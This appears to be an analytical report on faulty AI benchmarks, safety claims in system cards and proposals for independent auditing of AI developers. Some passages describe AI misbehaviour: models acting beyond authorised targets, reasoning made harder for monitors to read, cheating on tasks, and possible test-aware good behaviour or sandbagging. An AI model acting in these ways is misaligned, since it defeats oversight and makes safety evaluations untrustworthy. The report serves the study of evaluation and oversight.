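Anthropic sells the model that does ABA's auditing and also competes on many of the audited benchmarks. Claude might be more likely to call a task unfair if it would fail that task. The recalculated scores on Terminal-Bench 2 show no obvious sign of this. Among the top 15 agents after ABA's filtering, all six that use OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex moved up, while three of the four that use Claude Opus 4.6 moved down.

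### Whether errors matter if rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. One possible reason is that a faulty test can still rank models correctly. For example, a few wrong labels could hardly have changed the winner of the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest, because a neural network beat its rivals easily.

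Whether the order survives depends on how the models do on the faulty tasks. If b is the share of faulty tasks, then

score = (1 − b) × success on sound tasks + b × success on faulty tasks

If every model does equally well on the faulty tasks, those tasks shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the models' ranking. Suppose 19% of the tasks are faulty, and one model scores 2 points higher than another on the sound ones. The weaker model gets the higher overall score if it does at least 8.6 points better on the faulty tasks, perhaps because it happens to name its functions the way the tests expect. To overcome a 10-point deficit, it would need to do about 43 points better on the faulty tasks, which is much less likely.

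The order of the models stayed the same when Alibaba corrected HLE and stayed similar when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three agents kept their places after Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that ABA had flagged in transcript mode. Lower down, one agent rose eight places and another fell eight. But the agents from 5th to 15th place had started within 2 points of each other, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that chance alone can move a score by that much between runs, so most of these agents' original ranks were uncertain. Removing all flagged tasks moved Warp from 11th to 4th, while removing only those with major issues moved it from 11th to 15th.

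Terminal-Bench 2 is a clearer case of faulty tasks changing a result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% in the ForgeCode harness and 74.7% in the Terminus-KIRA harness. Without the flagged tasks, the scores were 88.2% and 88.4%, and Terminus-KIRA moved from 11th place to 4th. ForgeCode's entire lead came from tasks with suspected faults. The 7-point gap was too wide to be explained by variation between runs, since each agent attempts every task five times. ForgeCode may handle vague instructions better, which could be useful, or it may just happen to suit what the tests require.

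The rise in scores is weaker evidence of unfair tasks than it looks. The recalculated percentages on SWE-bench Verified imply that ABA removed about 36 tasks with major issues, of which the leading agent had passed only 6. Removing any 36 tasks that agents usually fail would raise the scores in the same way, even if the tasks were sound. The reviewers' agreement with 92% of the sampled findings is better evidence.

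A stable ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants the best of several agents, but a buyer who needs to know how often the agent will succeed has to rely on its score, which depends heavily on which tasks are included. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified scores 79.2% on the full benchmark, 84.1% when tasks with major issues are removed, and 90.8% when tasks with minor issues are removed too. It is joint first in all three cases.

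## Safety evaluations in system cards, and proposals for outside auditors

Anyone can audit a public benchmark, because its tasks and tests are published. Developers also run evaluations to decide whether a new model is safe to release. They report their conclusions in a system card, a long document that comes out with the model, but keep much of the evidence private.

### Two conclusions from September 2026

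Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It cites Anthropic's internal measures, which show no sustained doubling attributable to AI in the pace of development, and outside testing that was "consistent with this determination".

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the internal measures, and small choices in them may change the result. Suppose Claude makes 60% of the research work five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project then takes 0.6 / 5 + 0.4 = 0.52 of its former time, so research moves 1.9 times as fast. If Claude speeds up 65% of the work instead, the factor is 2.1. An outsider would need to see how Anthropic estimates that share before relying on an answer near 2.

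METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had API access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another used a dataset of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its findings can count against a dramatic acceleration but don't confirm that the true acceleration factor is below 2. Anthropic paid nothing for the work and could edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final text.

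The card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer never intended) as low. It bases this rating on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the month before Opus 5.5 came out. The report breaks its argument into numbered claims, so readers can find the step they doubt. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It rests on four weaker claims, drawn from earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each of the four supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are independent, but a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would undermine several at once. The report lists this among its limitations.

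OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. One piece of evidence is a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI reported at launch that, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A score of 0% is more reassuring when it comes from more runs. If a model has no failures in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 36 agents would go out of bounds if about 1,200 were at work, as in July.

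OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's behaviour has become harder to monitor, because its private reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the flags depended on reading that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to missed misbehaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 90 cases for Sol but only 45 for Astra, the flags would halve even though Astra behaved no better. But the detection rate would have to fall by half to explain the whole drop, and OpenAI saw most of the evasion in tests where it had told Astra to evade, so much of the improvement is probably real.

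| Evidence | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's measures of research speed | Only believe it |
| METR's tests of Opus 5.5 | Inspect the summary, and rerun any public task on the released model |
| Anthropic's argument on misalignment | Inspect the reasoning, but only believe most of the facts |
| OpenAI's test of staying within bounds | Build a similar test for the released models |
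| OpenAI's 54,000 internal tasks | Only believe it |

OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the card, but didn't keep one for the changing scores in its launch post. On 9 September it added details to the card about how the alignment tests relate to training, and a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the conclusion about alignment and both results, but omits the card's sentence about the limits that evaluation awareness places on them.

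### Less evidence for bigger claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidential inversion" in which claims become harder to reproduce as more depends on them. They put image-recognition results on ImageNet at the low-stakes end, where researchers share the code, the trained model and the test set. Capability benchmarks such as MMLU often have public questions. The pass rate on a safety test usually appears as one summary figure. When outside experts try to get help with weapons from a model, the developer tends to publish a few sentences and no protocol. They judge that a system card's conclusion about risks to society as a whole has almost no traceable method.

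They attribute part of the problem to a shift from descriptive to normative claims. Anyone with the prompts and the marking rules can test the claim that "the model refuses 94% of these prompts", but the claim that "the model is safe enough to release" needs a further argument about why 94% is enough.

The ranking is the researchers' judgment of five broad categories rather than a measurement. It ranks ordinary benchmarks too high, since nearly all the benchmark results in *Evaluation Cards* lacked a setting needed to rerun them. It also ranks the safety documents a little too low, since Anthropic's risk report explains its reasoning step by step. But the main pattern fits the September cards, since an outsider can run Opus 5.5 on a public coding benchmark but has no way to measure how fast Anthropic's researchers work.

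### What confidential access would solve

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone build one. Published tasks end up in training data. Details of a safeguard are useful to people who want to get past it, and a company's training methods are valuable to its rivals.

Confidential access almost completely prevents contamination, provided that the reviewers keep the tasks secret and don't work for a competitor. It also works for most trade secrets, which companies already show to financial auditors and potential buyers under non-disclosure agreements. Dangerous content and security details are harder to share safely, because each additional reader could leak them. To reduce that risk, reviewers can work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops. A more ambitious method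 runs the auditor's tests on the company's model inside sealed hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial of this method by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

None of this helps when the company's real worry is embarrassment or a lawsuit. Confidentiality then protects the company from its readers.

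Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to rerun an evaluation. If that were dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for each redaction. If that were also impossible, they could still mention the result, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. OpenAI's 54,000 tasks seem well suited to the middle tier, since an auditor could read them without making OpenAI's internal work public.

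The last tier is the most useful idea because it penalizes secrecy, but a conference can enforce it only on its own papers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards on their own websites, where no reviewer can make them weaken a claim. The proposal might still influence system cards indirectly, since they cite NeurIPS research and the EU draws on peer-reviewed work for its standards.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

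Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

| Level | Time and access | Could find | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Intentional concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
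| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, computing records, interviews and some training data | Carelessness; favourable results picked from many | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise visits and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

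At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. METR's test of Opus 5.5 is roughly a short audit of this kind. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit, which would cost $1 million or more, would help check both September conclusions. The auditors would rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether it had described them accurately. They would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that customers get the model the auditors tested, which outside evaluators can't assume today. They would need a large sample to compare rates of rare behaviour. If OpenAI's monitors flagged 1% of Sol's tasks and 0.5% of Astra's, a sample of 1,000 tasks from each would give about 10 flags against 5, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 tasks from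 each, the same rates would give about 100 flags against 50, which is unlikely to be chance.

At AAL-3, the auditors can look into anything, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work. Their certificates lapse when the system changes materially. But Brundage and colleagues think that a party who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They take the idea for AAL-4 from arms control and imagine it being used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

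In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some features of AAL-2, but OpenAI set the investigation's limits.

Frequent releases make it hard to tie an audit to each one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, so an audit that took months would still have been under way when the next model arrived. This supports the proposal to audit a company's practices continuously and repeat the detailed tests when something important changes.

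Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could expect more work if audits became routine. That interest doesn't make the proposed levels wrong, and the descriptions of what each level would miss are unusually frank given what these organizations could gain.

### What an evaluation report should state

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make a more modest proposal, a standard account of an evaluation's context called an audit card. It covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each of these, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of the result.

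The researchers scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors tested but 0.35 on access. They averaged 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which covers selection and payment, because 17 of the 20 gave no information on it. Seven of the reports were by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, and all seven scored 0 for integrity. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a careful evaluation could score badly.

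Practice has improved since then. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 opens with a note on payment and editing. METR (2026) opened its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar note on OpenAI's right of approval, and listed the access METR had. An audit card discloses such conflicts of interest, but readers still have to decide how much a conflict matters.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the right harness depends on the claim. To show what a model can do at its best, an evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user would build. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test a safeguard, the evaluator should attack it as a determined opponent would. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound. In one of the UK institute's hacking tests, increasing the budget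 tenfold improved performance by up to 59%.

The playbook also asks evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR's estimated time horizon for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to 6 when successes achieved by cheating were removed. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, so the correct answers are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one.

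This is sound technical advice, and OpenAI already gives METR and Apollo the private reasoning they need to follow it. But a footnote sets aside the question of how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is what the claim that Astra is "better aligned" is about. The playbook also leaves out the terms of the relationship:

| Proposal | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
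| Middle tier for NeurIPS papers | Private evidence, for a panel or approved auditors | The conference's panel or approved auditors do the review | Public summary, with reasons for redactions |
| AAL-2 | Internal logs, records and staff | Accreditation, several sources of income, waiting periods between jobs | Public version may be redacted; the company may correct errors of fact |
| Audit Cards | No minimum, but the report states it | Disclosure of selection and payment | Redactions allowed |
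| OpenAI's playbook | Advice on harnesses; private reasoning where needed | No terms | Detailed report, subject to security and confidentiality |

OpenAI's list of what a report should contain would improve almost any evaluation in this field, but an evaluator who followed all of it could still need the company's permission to publish.

### What laws and pledges require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a right of access. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but it leaves the testing to the developer. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but the Act doesn't oblige it to examine every release.

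Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by hiring a friendly auditor or none at all.

Earlier that month, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions the call to pace AI development that contained this commitment, then names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. METR's 10 business days of API access must have begun before Anthropic made the commitment, so they don't show how embedding will work. METR's October assessment at Anthropic is a better guide. In that assessment, the company controlled how much of the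 evidence METR could publish.

Anthropic's safety policy, as Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, also promises public risk reports with few redactions and private versions for outside reviewers. Such promises depend on thresholds that the companies write themselves. The August risk report has a section on Anthropic's updated threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 on the same subject a month later. OpenAI treats a model as Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and an auditor would have to ask OpenAI what number counts as "many".

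### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The outside tests of both Opus 5.5 and Sol depended on access that the developer could refuse, a risk that METR also weighed when it wrote about the Hugging Face attack. Auditors face more pressure not to offend a developer that also pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors earn income from several sources, but there are few leading developers. An auditor paid equally by six of them would lose a sixth of its revenue by offending one.

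Their other remedies include standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most lenient auditor, and a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States has had such a body for the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by waiting until a model is released. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models for METR's November update. Any customer can buy access to those models, so a developer can't easily punish a critic by withdrawing it. But the results come too late to influence the release, and evaluators can't learn anything from a public API about models that the company keeps for itself.

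In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1, Leicht doubts that evaluators are independent even when developers don't pay them. The donors behind many evaluation groups also fund organisations that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse the groups of creating demand for their own services. He suggests having for-profit firms run the tests and governments or civil society decide which tests to order. That would reduce the conflict of interest involving donors, but it would reduce the one involving developers only if someone else paid for the tests, which is why AAL-3 requires another source of money.

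Leicht also argues that alarming results benefit both evaluators, by bringing them attention, and developers, by making their products look powerful. METR's refusal to endorse its longest time horizon for Sol partly counters this argument.

Leicht's complaint about ambiguity has held up better. He compares many results to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. For example, a worried reader may take Astra's ability to evade OpenAI's monitors as a sign that the model can hide what it is doing, while a less worried reader may point out that OpenAI had told it to. Leicht would like evaluators to focus on what models tend to do unprompted. OpenAI tried to do this in its simulation with real coding tasks, but that is the evidence outsiders are least able to examine.

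Finally, Leicht warns that each worrying result that changes nothing makes the next one easier to ignore. OpenAI's response to Astra is a partial exception. After deciding that the model might reach the Critical level, OpenAI tightened security, restricted internal use, paused work that didn't comply and added monitoring before release. However, OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response. Leicht proposes that someone turn the results into a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. METR partly does this in its summary for Opus 5.5 by naming the two questions it tried to answer, but neither was whether to release the model.
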